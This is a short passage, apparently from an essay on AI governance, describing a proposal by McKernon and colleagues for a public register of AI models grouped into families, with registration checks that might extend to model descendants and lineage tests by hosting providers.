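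A public register could hold these records without requiring an entry for every copy. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping models into families and having developers update information only for the most capable members on each important measure. They would also require businesses that use advanced models to check that they are registered. If that check also covered descendants, a hosting site or cloud company would have a reason to refuse a model with no stated parent, or to run a lineage test before accepting it.
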